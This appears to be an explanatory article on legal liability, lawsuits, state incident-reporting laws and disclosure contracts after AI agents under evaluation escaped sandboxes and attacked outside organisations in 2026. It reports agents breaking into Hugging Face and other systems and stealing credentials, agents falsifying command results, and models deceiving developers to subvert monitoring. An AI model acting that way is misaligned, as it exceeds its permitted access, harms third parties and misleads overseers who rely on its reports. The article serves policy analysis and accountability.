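A negligence claim avoids most of the difficulty about intent. The injured party has to show that the developer or evaluator failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Evidence against OpenAI might include letting sandboxes reach a service with internet access and keeping the evaluation running after the June alert. A defendant could reply that its precautions were normal at the time, as AISI said of its own settings. Courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, and much of Hugging Face's loss was probably staff time and specialists' fees.

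According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute is whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only for harm they could have prevented with reasonable precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for the stricter rule. Under its proposal, a victim could recover the full loss from either the hosting provider or the model's user without proving carelessness. This would help victims a lot, but if "hosting provider" included cloud companies, Modal could have to pay even though its isolation held and it had no part in the test.

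Contract law is more predictable but usually protects only the parties to the contract. Anthropic can hold Irregular to their agreement. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so the terms of service might give Hugging Face a claim. The owner of the website that Claude attacked probably had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular.

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), has ruled out this defence since January. The section applies only to civil cases, and the claimant must still prove everything else, including the defendant's knowledge where the law requires it.

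### Proceedings since July

Three cases against OpenAI cite the attack on Hugging Face, and all three are civil. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued under California's unfair-competition and computer-access laws. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST wasn't a victim of the attack, but it says that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. The court may have to decide whether that gives LASST the right to sue.

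The same week, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. The request extends beyond testing to advertising and children's use of ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming unfair competition and a public nuisance. Neither claim necessarily depends on whether anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so the case may be easier to win than one under a computer-access law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem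 every major AI lab has identified.

These are allegations, and a court could reject them. In the meantime, Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including what risks they considered, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. It could also hurt a company that wrote down a danger and then ignored it.

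### Do reporting duties reach unreleased models?

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations), not by whether the developer has released it. An unreleased model can therefore fall under the law. But a developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", and the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) limits that term to four categories:

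| Category | Does the July attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Apparently not, since no published account describes harm on that scale |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
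| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth category, which concerns deception, and covers only evaluations designed to bring out that deception. ExploitGym was designed to measure exploitation. METR found agents falsifying command results, so the fourth category might apply. Those tests were small, though, and OpenAI could argue that they didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED's conclusion that OpenAI had no duty to report is therefore plausible but not certain.

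New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it didn't apply in July. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same four categories. Its deadline is 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days after discovery in California. The bill exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and gives victims no right to sue for violations.

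Both laws place the reporting duty on developers, so an outside evaluator that hasn't trained a frontier model doesn't have to report incidents under them. The reports go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests. Neither law's incident-reporting rules require a developer whose model attacks another organisation to notify that organisation. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, KQED notes, so a company attacked by an AI agent may have a clearer duty to disclose the incident than the agent's developer.

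### Who was told, and when

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, first three incidents | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Hugging Face break-in, July 11–13 | From April | July 25–28 |
| Linked to the tests | By July 20 | July 24 | July 28 |
| Told those affected | Contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials on July 20 | Sent notices on July 27 | No date in Pinsent Masons' account |
| Told the public | July 21 | July 30 | August 4 |

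Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and announced it on July 16, so OpenAI's contact mainly helped to identify the source. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Without Anthropic's notice, they might never have replaced the stolen credentials. The company was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Anthropic identified the incidents on a Friday and sent the notices the following Monday. That was fast compared with the months the intrusions had gone unnoticed, but someone else could have used the same weak passwords over the weekend. An evaluator can send a short warning as soon as it knows which system is affected and add the details later.

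AISI disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the authorities on the day it discovered the activity, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code would still have needed to know that the people vouching for it were invented.

Public disclosure may also be far from complete. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the remaining incidents may have affected no outsiders, and OpenAI may have notified some victims privately, so these figures don't show how many victims remain unaware.

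### A contractual right to find out later

The SC Media commentary proposes two contract terms for organisations that buy evaluations. Under the first, the evaluator must notify a customer of any material defect in an environment, harness or shared service that the customer's runs used, even if another customer's test revealed it. Under the second, the customer can ask the evaluator to check the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and report which ones were affected.

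The first term would help in cases like Irregular's faulty scenario, which affected three developers. If a clause covered only a customer's own engagement, Irregular might not have to warn the other two developers when one found the fault.

To answer such a request, the evaluator needs a dated record of each run's configuration, including whether the run shared services with other customers. According to the commentary, this is difficult in practice because logs expire and the team that runs a test may not be the team that maintains the harness. To address two likely objections, the commentary limits notices to material defects in systems the customer used and leaves other customers' confidential information out of the results.

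Other objections are harder to answer. Detailed logs can contain working exploits, so keeping them for years gives attackers more time to steal them. The evaluator can reduce that risk by deleting the full transcript sooner than the configuration record. An evaluator that must report every serious defect may look for fewer, unless the contract also requires regular checks.

The proposal also does not help outside organisations, because only the customer receives the notice. Developers and evaluators could add a clause that names who must warn any outside organisation an agent reaches and sets a deadline in hours. With such a clause, Anthropic and Irregular would have known in advance which of them had to give the warning in July.
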